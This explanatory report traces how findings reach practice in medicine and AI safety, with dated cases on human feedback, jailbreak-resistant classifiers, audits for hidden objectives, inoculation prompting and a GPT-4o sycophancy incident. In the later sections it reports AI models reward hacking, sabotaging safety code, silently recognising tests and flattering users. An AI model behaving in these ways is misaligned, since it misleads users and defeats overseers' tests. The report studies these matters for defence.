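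The journal retracted the flawed paper in December 2024, after the practice had ended and more than four years after critics had pointed out the paper's faults. By then other researchers had cited it thousands of times. Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) describes an analysis that found 61 systematic reviews containing at least one retracted study, so a bad result can enter the evidence that panels rely on.

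Ivermectin, a drug for parasites, spread in a similar way. In late 2020 an Egyptian preprint reported about 90% fewer deaths, and meta-analyses that included it favoured the drug. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021, after a student, Jack Lawrence, found copied text and repeated patient records. Even so, US prescriptions reached more than 88,000 in one week that August, compared with about 3,600 a week before the pandemic, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2022 the TOGETHER trial in Brazil reported no clear benefit in 1,358 patients.

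A systematic review would not have protected anyone from the Egyptian paper, because reviewers usually work from published summaries and assume that the patients existed. Lawrence and colleagues have since argued that reviewers should ask for the records of individual patients.

### How living guidelines work

Living guidelines suit questions that matter to patients, have no settled answer and are likely to attract new studies. Much AI safety evidence would fit that description. For a living guideline, staff repeat the literature search at short intervals, and the people running the guideline decide whether a new study could change a recommendation. If it could, they update the meta-analysis and call the panel together. During the first year of the pandemic, an Australian taskforce updated its COVID-19 guideline every week.

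BMJ Rapid Recommendations, which the *BMJ* and the MAGIC foundation launched in 2016, work in a similar way for single questions. A study that could change practice triggers the process, and the aim is to publish advice within 90 days. WHO worked with the *BMJ* and MAGIC during the pandemic. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2020) describes a standing panel of 23 people, including two patients who had survived the disease. None had a relevant conflict of interest. Before the discussion began, the panel agreed that a simple majority would decide the direction of a recommendation and that a strong recommendation would need 80% of the vote.

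The panel did need a vote on corticosteroids. It had data from eight trials, seven of them much smaller than RECOVERY, and rated the certainty as moderate under GRADE. The estimate was 87 fewer deaths per 1,000 critically ill patients. The panel strongly recommended corticosteroids for severe and critical illness and conditionally advised against them in milder cases.

WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020) dates the trigger for the guideline to 22 June, so the process took 72 days and met the 90-day target. The panel reviewed the evidence after 25 days, and publication took another 47. WHO timed the guideline to appear with the meta-analysis and three of the trials behind it. This let readers check the evidence, but a provisional recommendation in July could have reached countries without their own panels much sooner.

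WHO was slower still on hydroxychloroquine. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2021) strongly advises against the drug, but the panel reached that position only after WHO's own large trial appeared in a journal in December 2020, six months after RECOVERY announced its negative result.

Living guidelines also need a way to withdraw advice. WHO conditionally recommended the antibody drug sotrovimab in January 2022 and strongly advised against it that September, because laboratory tests suggested it no longer worked against new coronavirus variants. The original trial had become only indirect evidence, like the early beta-blocker trials.

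Continuous updating has drawbacks. A panel that looks at the data every month has more chances to be misled by a lucky early result, and frequent revisions can confuse doctors. It also takes a lot of work. *GUIDE* includes a rare count of the hours. To update one question about lenses for cataract patients, specialists spent 33 hours screening titles and abstracts, 21 reading full papers, 76 extracting and pooling data, and 8 grading the evidence. An eight-member committee then deliberated over three days. At 138 hours each, 30 such questions would take one person more than two years, not counting the committee's time.

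### How quickly guidelines go out of date

Two studies of how long guidelines stay current suggest how often panels need to review them. In one, Paul Shekelle and colleagues (2001) asked experts about 17 guidelines from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and searched for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. The researchers estimated that one in ten guidelines is out of date after 3.6 years and half are after 5.8, and advised panels to reassess them every three years.

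Laura Martínez García and colleagues (2014) instead followed 113 individual recommendations from four Spanish guidelines and looked for evidence that would change them.

| Years since the guideline | Recommendations still valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 81.3% |
| 4 | 77.8% |

These figures measure different things, because a guideline can contain an outdated recommendation and still seem broadly sound to an expert. If each of 20 recommendations independently had a 92% chance of staying valid for a year, only about one guideline in five would finish the year with nothing out of date. But more than three-quarters of the Spanish recommendations were still valid after four years, so most of the work in a complete revision would have gone into advice that did not need to change. That favours revising recommendations one at a time. However, both samples were small, and evidence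 on COVID-19 drugs went out of date far more quickly.

### Updating guidelines with AI

Software can help with the searching, but there is a trade-off between recall (the share of relevant studies that a search finds) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant). Systematic reviewers want nearly perfect recall and accept thousands of irrelevant results. Borchert and colleagues, whose 2025 study also measured lags in German cancer guidelines, instead built filters to produce a short list of trials that might justify an early update.

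Borchert and colleagues tested the filters against two updates by human reviewers. For cancer of the oesophagus, limiting the search to trials in phase III or later returned 55 papers, including 20 of the 35 relevant ones. For Hodgkin lymphoma, adding a filter for statistically significant results returned ten papers, all relevant, but missed 30 other relevant papers. They intend the tool to supplement full reviews, and these gaps mean it could not replace them. The significance filter is especially risky when reviewers are deciding whether to withdraw old advice, because it can hide trials showing that a recommended treatment makes no difference.

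GUIDE, a Chinese system that its developers described in October 2026, covers every step from framing the question to drafting the recommendation. Pairs of AI agents independently search for papers, screen them and extract data, and a human expert decides when they disagree. Experts also check the question, the evidence ratings and the final wording.

On 12 questions from NICE's eye guidelines, GUIDE and a specialist found 89% of the studies that NICE had included, gave the same certainty rating as NICE 86% of the time, and reached consistent recommendations for 92% of the questions. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, 47 of them human work. When the developers removed the experts and the cross-checking, recall fell to 80% and agreement on certainty to 69%. The automated version tended to treat trials as well run when their reports left out important details. That test used GPT-4.1,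 a model from early 2025, so a current model might do better.

The cross-checking fails when both agents miss the same number in a paper, because their outputs match and nobody gets an alert. All of the data errors in the eye questions were omissions of this kind. Data extraction was 98% accurate for those questions but only 81% accurate for 20 questions from other specialties.

The developers also tested GUIDE on a current question, whether cataract patients should be offered lenses that help with both near and distance vision. NICE had advised against them in 2017. GUIDE and two specialists produced a new draft in 192 minutes, while a separate human team took 23 days. Both drafts recommended that doctors consider the lenses. Fifteen eye specialists, who did not know who had produced each draft, rated GUIDE's 3.73 out of 5 on average and the human team's 3.87.

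The difference was not statistically significant, but 15 people rating one recommendation cannot show that the two methods are equally good. Part of GUIDE's saving also came from replacing most of the committee with AI agents, including a virtual patient. Their discussion is a doubtful substitute for a real patient's view of which risks are worth taking. There is a much stronger case for using AI to screen papers and extract data, with people checking the results.

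### Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis

On 8 November 2001, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two trials that reshaped intensive care. Each came from a single hospital and reported a large drop in deaths, but bigger trials later failed to confirm either benefit.

Emanuel Rivers and colleagues at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit ran the first trial. They randomly assigned 263 patients with severe sepsis to standard care or six hours of early goal-directed therapy. In the goal-directed group, staff used a catheter in a large vein near the heart to measure pressure and the oxygen left in returning blood. If the readings missed set targets, they gave fluids, drugs to support the circulation or blood transfusions. In hospital, 30.5% of the goal-directed group died, compared with 46.5% of the standard-care group.

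The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a joint effort by intensive-care societies, put the targets into its 2004 guideline. The campaign's early funders included Edwards Lifesciences, which made the catheter. In 2008 the campaign strongly recommended the protocol, although it rated the evidence as low quality. That decision could have fallen under GRADE's exception for life-threatening illnesses such as sepsis.

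Three much larger trials then compared the protocol with usual care.

| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 | 1 American | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | In hospital |
| ProCESS, 2014 | 31 American | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | Within 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | 51, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | Within 90 days |
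| ProMISe, 2015 | 56 English | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | Within 90 days |

ProCESS also had a third group, not in the table, whose simpler protocol did no better. Pooling patients from the three later trials confirmed that goal-directed therapy did not save lives and cost more.

Rivers and colleagues may still have been right about their own patients. By 2014 doctors recognised sepsis sooner and gave antibiotics and fluids earlier, partly because of the attention the Detroit trial had attracted. The later trials cannot show whether the protocol worked when usual care was poor or whether one small trial exaggerated its effect.

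The campaign made the catheter measurements optional in 2015 and dropped the targets in a guideline published in January 2017, nearly three years after ProCESS. A national US quality measure that began in October 2015 still accepted the measurements as one way to comply. The slow withdrawal probably did less harm than it could have, because many hospitals had never followed the full protocol and so had spared patients an unnecessary procedure. In ProCESS, staff hardly ever used the oxygen-measuring catheter on patients outside the goal-directed group.

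### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

The other trial came from Leuven in Belgium. Severe illness often raises blood sugar, and doctors had usually treated only very high levels. Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive-care unit to either this usual treatment or enough insulin to keep their blood sugar at 80 to 110 mg/dL, the normal fasting range. In intensive care, 8.0% of patients on the usual treatment died, compared with 4.6% of those on the tighter control, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

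By 2004, American endocrinologists were recommending an upper blood sugar limit of 110 mg/dL in intensive care, while the Surviving Sepsis Campaign advised a looser limit of 150. In 2006, a second Leuven trial, in medical patients, found no clear reduction in deaths overall. In 2008, German researchers reported that they had stopped tight control early in their trial because 17% of the patients receiving it had developed dangerously low blood sugar, compared with 4% under conventional treatment.

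The decisive trial was NICE-SUGAR (2009), with 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals. After 90 days, 27.5% of the patients whose blood sugar was tightly controlled had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a limit of 180 mg/dL. That is about one extra death for every 38 people treated with tight control. Severe low blood sugar affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

Guideline writers reacted within three months. In June 2009, two leading American associations jointly recommended keeping blood sugar between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Doctors were slower to change. Daniel Niven and colleagues (2015) examined 353,464 admissions to American intensive-care units from 2001 to 2012. Tight control became steadily more common after the Leuven trial, and it did not decline after NICE-SUGAR. Cases of low blood sugar fell by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so some doctors had become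 more careful. The records are an imperfect measure of practice because they show patients' blood sugar, not what their doctors were aiming for.

Differences in feeding may explain why the trials disagreed. The Leuven team gave patients a lot of sugar and other nutrition through a vein from the start, while most NICE-SUGAR patients received food through a tube into the gut. In 2023 a Belgian trial of 9,230 patients withheld early feeding through a vein and found that tight blood sugar control neither reduced nor increased deaths. Tight control may have helped in Leuven because it treated high blood sugar that the local feeding policy had made worse.

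Other practices have been just as hard to remove. *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Parsons Leigh, Niven and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of albumin, a protein solution that doctors use to replace fluids. Trials found no benefit for most patients and harm in those with brain injuries, some of whom continued to receive it even so. The team also found few studies of how to stop a practice once it is routine. Hydroxychloroquine may have been easier to abandon because doctors had used it for COVID-19 for only a few weeks, whereas by 2009 many intensive-care units had spent years training nurses and writing insulin protocols for tight control.

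### What a count of 396 reversals can show

Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) read more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found 396 medical reversals, or about 13% of the trials. A fifth of the reversals concerned heart disease, and a third concerned drugs.

Many of the trials behind the 13% tested new treatments that nobody had yet adopted, so the figure doesn't measure how much of medical practice is wrong. An earlier study by Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) used a better denominator, the 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 reversed the practice and 138 supported it.

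Even that 40% probably overstates the problem. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, rather than ones like setting broken legs, and leading journals favor surprising results. On the other hand, many doubtful practices never get a large trial, so they aren't counted. Some reversals may also be mistaken, since a single new trial can be misleading, as the old ones were.

The 396 cases establish that reversals occur in every major field of medicine and are common enough for a health system to plan for them. They cannot show whether fast adoption makes a reversal more likely. To find out, researchers would have to record how quickly doctors adopted each practice, then compare the speeds for reversed practices with those for practices that survived testing.

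### When to move fast

In the FAST framework, Enola Proctor and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should measure and explain speed. They ask researchers to state whose view of speed they are taking, which two events they are timing, what sped the process up or slowed it down, and what effects the pace had. Thomson and colleagues draw on the framework to argue that quick implementation is most likely when the risk is low, the evidence is strong and the organisation is ready. They add that a deliberate delay can leave time to adapt a practice so that it lasts.

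Hydroxychloroquine had a long safety record and was easy to prescribe, so it is not enough for a treatment to be readily available and apparently low-risk to justify adopting it quickly. Dexamethasone differed in the strength of its evidence. Waiting to use it would also have done harm. Science Focus' *Low-cost steroid dexamethasone a 'major breakthrough' in cutting COVID-19 deaths* reports the researchers' estimate that 4,000 to 5,000 lives could have been saved if doctors had known about the drug's effect from the start of the pandemic.

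The blood-sugar trials can illustrate a threshold for acting, which FAST does not set. Suppose a hospital in 2002 had believed that tight control would either prevent 34 deaths per 1,000 patients, as in Leuven, or cause 26, as in NICE-SUGAR. The trials counted deaths over different periods, so these numbers are rough. Adopting the practice would have been expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance that Leuven was right exceeded 26/(34 + 26), or 43%.

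This leaves out how long each outcome lasts. If Leuven was right, adopting early saves extra lives only until a larger trial persuades everyone else. If it was wrong, adopting early causes extra deaths until hospitals stop, which may be long after that trial. Say the trial takes three years and withdrawal takes another six. For a hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year, the possible gain is 34 × 3 = 102 lives and the possible loss is 26 × 9 = 234. To justify adopting early, the chance that Leuven was right then has to exceed 234/(102 + 234), or about 70%.

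| Years until a larger trial | Further years until withdrawal | Chance of being right needed to adopt now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 95% |

If hospitals could abandon a failed practice within six months, they could reasonably adopt promising ones on weaker evidence. But if a decisive trial is only three months away, adopting a practice before the results requires near certainty. RECOVERY recruited its patients in under three months, so doctors who were unsure about dexamethasone lost little by waiting. They could also enrol their patients in the trial, which gave some patients the drug immediately and helped produce the result sooner.

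## Dated case histories: AI safety findings that reached company practice

An AI safety finding can reach practice very quickly because the company that runs the experiment often also owns the product the result applies to and decides when to publish. Hospitals, by contrast, had to wait for RECOVERY's investigators to report the dexamethasone result. Five of the six findings traced here entered at least one company's practice within about four months of publication, some of them before publication. The sixth, which is the oldest, took more than four years.

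### Learning from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to train AI systems on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A model called a reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the clips score a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip.

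OpenAI researchers tried the method on language models in 2019. In January 2022 the company announced InstructGPT, a set of models refined with human feedback, and made them the default for its paying customers. Few safety methods improve a product so much for so little money. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and the extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

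The adoption date is less certain than the announcement suggests. According to OpenAI's later model index, its default models in early 2022 were trained to imitate answers that people had written or rated highly. The first model on sale that was also trained with reinforcement learning came out in November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. The lag from the 2017 paper is therefore four years and seven months if the method is defined loosely enough to include the earlier models, and five years and five months if it requires reinforcement learning.

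Doubts about the evidence probably explain little of this delay. In 2017 OpenAI had no language product in which to use the finding, and it didn't open one to outside developers until June 2020.

Anthropic became a second user of the method when it released its Claude model in March 2023. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had co-founded the company two years earlier, so the method spread through people changing jobs as well as through published research. The method has since become general practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, companies now typically combine human feedback with imitation of good examples and feedback from other AI models. However, training for human approval can teach a model to flatter.

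### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that stands in for a harmful one. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, proposed testing both what harm a model could do and whether it tended to do it. Developers would use the results to make decisions about training, release and security. The paper reported no experiment of its own.

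OpenAI had already published one such test. Its system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, described how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. The centre found early versions ineffective at this, though it did not test the final version. The system card came out two months before the Shevlane paper, so the lag to first use is negative.

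Companies then wrote such tests into their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, about four months after the Shevlane paper. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the promises in Seoul.

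The first frameworks required fairly little of companies, since each developer chose its own thresholds and the strictest protections would apply only to future models. Political pressure also encouraged adoption, because the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic activated its next level of protection in May 2025, 20 months after publishing its policy. A study that treated publication as the date of adoption would miss this delay.

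The idea also spread in China. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that 17 companies pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for developers, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

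Public documents can also make a company look slower than it is. Zhang and colleagues mention that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results. If so, the public record would show DeepSeek adopting these tests later than it actually did, or not at all.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's framework created a need for better safeguards against misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying for weapons because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

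In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a defence from separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. They first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, which the researchers translated and rephrased for variety. They used the examples to train one classifier that checks the user's input and another that checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

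To test an early version of the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One apparent success came from a fault in the software around the classifiers, so the installation needed testing as well as the method.

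That version refused too many harmless requests. Another version, which needed less computation, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. The test used prepared attacks, which are easier to resist than people who can adapt. In a public trial in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

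Anthropic deployed the classifiers anyway, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May, about four months after the paper. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed this level of protection but could not rule it out. It had started preparing after its previous model showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and approved users could get exemptions for legitimate work.

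This narrow scope probably made adoption easier, since most customers would never notice the safeguard. Anthropic also had a deadline, the approaching release, and its own framework gave it a reason to accept the safeguard's drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues did the research to meet commitments under that framework, so the safeguard had a likely user before they published anything.

Sharma and colleagues had called their system practical to deploy, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that its computing demands and refusals limited where Anthropic could use it. Their version runs a lightweight check on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. In a trial on live traffic, in which it blocked nothing, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

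Cunningham and colleagues also reduced the extra compute to one-fortieth of what an intermediate design needed, which was about 50% more than the original type of system needed. Applied to the original 23.7%, those ratios imply about 0.9% extra compute, a rough estimate because the systems protected different models. This suggests that Anthropic adopted the safeguard when it still needed a lot of compute and made it more efficient afterwards.

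OpenAI introduced a similar two-stage safeguard for biological risks with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. This does not show that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, because companies had used classifiers to filter harmful content for years. The main new element in Anthropic's paper was its method of generating training examples from written rules.

Classifiers also need regular testing after adoption because attackers keep trying new methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes prize competitions, held from April to September 2026, that invited attacks on the biological weapons classifiers. The company compared the results with those of an automated attack system it had built to find weaknesses.

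### Audits for hidden objectives

A model could behave well in ordinary tests while pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether investigators could find such an aim. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in its training, including by exploiting their supposed flaws. This aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

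Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three could examine its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and did not find it. This shows that such an investigation can succeed, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The researchers had also planted the objective, which may have made it easier to find than one that arises by accident.

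Ten weeks later, the system card for Claude Opus 4 included Anthropic's first broad alignment assessment, a search for hidden goals, deception and other unwanted tendencies. Anthropic found no sign of a coherent hidden goal, but early versions followed harmful instructions too readily, so it changed the training before release. That correction is better evidence that a company uses a method than a statement that it has adopted one.

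Anthropic already had the researchers, the model and the training data, which made adoption easy. Outside auditors usually have no more access than the team that failed. The method could therefore spread to other developers with similar staff but remain unavailable to most independent investigators.

It is hard to say who used the method first, because "alignment assessment" covers several kinds of test. OpenAI had reported tests in its 2024 system cards for the o1 models in which Apollo Research, an independent group, checked the models for deceptive scheming. Apollo examined behaviour in staged situations, whereas investigators in the Anthropic experiment also used the model's internals and training data.

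In January 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that, in a test, its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch. Anthropic had by then been using such audits for about eight months, so part of the validation came after adoption.

### Inoculation prompting

Models sometimes learn to cheat during training, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to link the behaviour to the instruction rather than adopt it as a general habit.

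Two papers introduced the method in October 2025. In a simple demonstration, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model still used capitals but answered in English. Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that asking a model to cheat during training reduced later cheating without much loss of useful skills.

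Anthropic reported a larger test in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks they knew it could cheat on. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When they asked it to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated on almost every training task.

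Developers therefore still need to fix tasks that reward cheating, but the method is an easy backup for the ones they miss, since they only have to add a few words to the training prompts. In the same paper, Anthropic disclosed that it had begun using the method to train Claude. This was the first documented use, less than two months after the October papers.

This case is the least well documented of the six. Anthropic did not list the models or training tasks involved, or say when it started using the method. Customers cannot see training prompts, so outsiders cannot easily check. No known public record shows a second company using the method, but another developer could have adopted it without mentioning it.

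### Turning internal activity into text

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published on 7 May 2026, introduced a way to turn activations into sentences. Researchers start with two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The reasoning is that a description must contain real information if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it.

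A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The tool's descriptions sometimes include false details about the text the model was reading, and mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them with other methods.

The company used the tool to look for signs that models recognise tests without saying so. It found them 16% of the time in a coding test of destructive behaviour, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also found them 26% of the time on a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations.

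Anthropic also tried the tool on a version of the chocolate-recipe model. Automated investigators with no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of these autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The lag from publication to use is negative, because the model came out in February 2026, three months before the paper.

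In May, Anthropic considered the tool too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December such tools were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

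Examining activations directly seems to have become worthwhile as two problems made it more useful. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading the chain of thought. Anthropic also had to investigate cases in which its models had attacked real computer systems.

Anthropic released code and trained versions for several open models, which should help other developers try the method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved towards practical problems, but this does not mean that the team uses the same method.

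### The dates side by side

The lags below run from the first public result to the first documented use. A negative figure means that use came first.

| Finding | First public result | First documented use | Lag | Second company | Strength of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, OpenAI; with reinforcement learning, November 2022 | 4 years 7 months; or 5 years 5 months | Anthropic, March 2023 | Strong: papers, product announcements and an index of training methods |
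| Dangerous-capability tests | May 2023 (proposal) | March 2023, OpenAI; in a company framework, September 2023, Anthropic | −2 months; or about 4 months | For frameworks, OpenAI, December 2023 | Strong for the policies, weaker for how companies apply them |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025, Anthropic | About 4 months | OpenAI used a similar safeguard in July 2025; no clear link | Strong: paper and dated deployment report |
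| Audits for hidden objectives | March 2025 | May 2025, Anthropic | About 10 weeks | None found for audits using internals; OpenAI reported behavioural tests in 2024 | Strong for the assessment, which reports results |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025, Anthropic | Less than 2 months | None found | Weak: a company statement with few details |
| Activation-to-text tools | May 2026 (Anthropic's version) | February 2026, Anthropic | −3 months | None found | Moderate: detailed audit examples, but little on the later monitors |

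### Why the lags look so short

The table includes only findings that reached practice, so the recent ones had to be adopted quickly to be included. This selection problem, which the kidney-disease trials in Alper's protocol share, could explain why the lags appear to shrink from years to weeks. Two of the last four findings also share a release date, 22 May 2025, and all four come from Anthropic, so they are better evidence about one company that publishes a lot of its safety work than about the industry.

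Some of the missing cases would be research that companies had good reason not to adopt. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activations into simpler parts, after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. This decision would not appear in a count of adopted findings and might be wrongly treated as a delay in a count of unused ones.

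Changing the starting point can also add years to a lag. Google researchers and colleagues published Patchscopes, a method that uses a language model to explain activations in words, in January 2024. If Patchscopes counts as the first public activation-to-text tool, the lag to the Opus 4.6 audit is about two years instead of minus three months. Patchscopes works differently from Anthropic's tool, so neither starting point is clearly right. Before looking at the dates, a researcher has to decide how similar two methods must be to count as the same finding.

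The delay is even harder to measure when a company does the research itself. The relevant dates are when staff first got a convincing result, when the company first used it, when it published the research, and when it disclosed the use. Outsiders usually know only the last two. Attackers were already testing prototypes of constitutional classifiers in 2024, so the four months from paper to deployment leave out part of the work. The company had also finished at least one audit using activation-to-text tools before it published the method.

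A company may also publish a method because the method has worked in its products. The measured lag from publication to adoption will then be short or negative, however long the company took to act on the original result. Drug companies also run their own trials, but they normally have to show the results to a regulator before they can sell the drug. AI developers don't have to follow a fixed order like this. If they recorded the dates of the first internal result and the first production use, researchers could at least measure how long the internal steps took.

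None of the six cases clearly shows a company reading an outsider's finding and adopting it. The Alignment Research Center was independent, but it worked directly with the companies whose models it tested. Tan's team published on inoculation prompting at almost the same time as researchers connected with Anthropic did. Medical lag studies mostly concern treatments that one group tests and thousands of others must take up, and these cases show little of that kind of spread.

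The time until a second company uses a finding is a closer match. Anthropic's products used human feedback 14 months after OpenAI's did, and OpenAI adopted a safety framework three months after Anthropic. But both figures come from two developers that share former colleagues and watch each other closely. The Frontier Model Forum lists human feedback, classifiers and simple detectors that read activations among the methods its members use or are researching. The list does not separate use from research or name the company behind each method, so it does not show how many members have adopted any one of them.

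## Incident reports: known findings that were missed or misapplied

Histories of adopted findings leave out those that companies could have applied but did not. Some of these come to light in companies' incident reports. Two cases are especially well documented. One involves a model that flattered its users, and the other involves training that can teach models to hide their reasoning.

### What researchers knew about sycophancy by 2023

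Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the cost of truth. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested for it by giving models a short description of an imaginary user, followed by a question on, for example, politics or philosophy. On the philosophy questions, the largest models chose, more than 90% of the time, the answer that such a user would favour. Training on human feedback did not remove the tendency.

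In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues reported sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user just asked whether they were sure. The researchers also found a likely cause in records of human feedback. People tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and sometimes chose a well-written false answer over a correct one, so a reward model trained on such choices learns to score agreement highly.

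Google researchers had shown two months earlier that a little extra training on artificial examples could reduce sycophancy. By the end of 2023, any developer could read how to test for it, what probably caused it and one way to reduce it.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

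The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, automated tests of the update's behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version and their reactions were compared with other users'. They seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

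OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favorable metrics. It released the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor guide because it measured whether users liked the model, and the 2023 research had found that people often like sycophantic answers. Medicine has made the same kind of mistake. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they reasonably assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that two of these drugs increased deaths, even though the trial had enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed.

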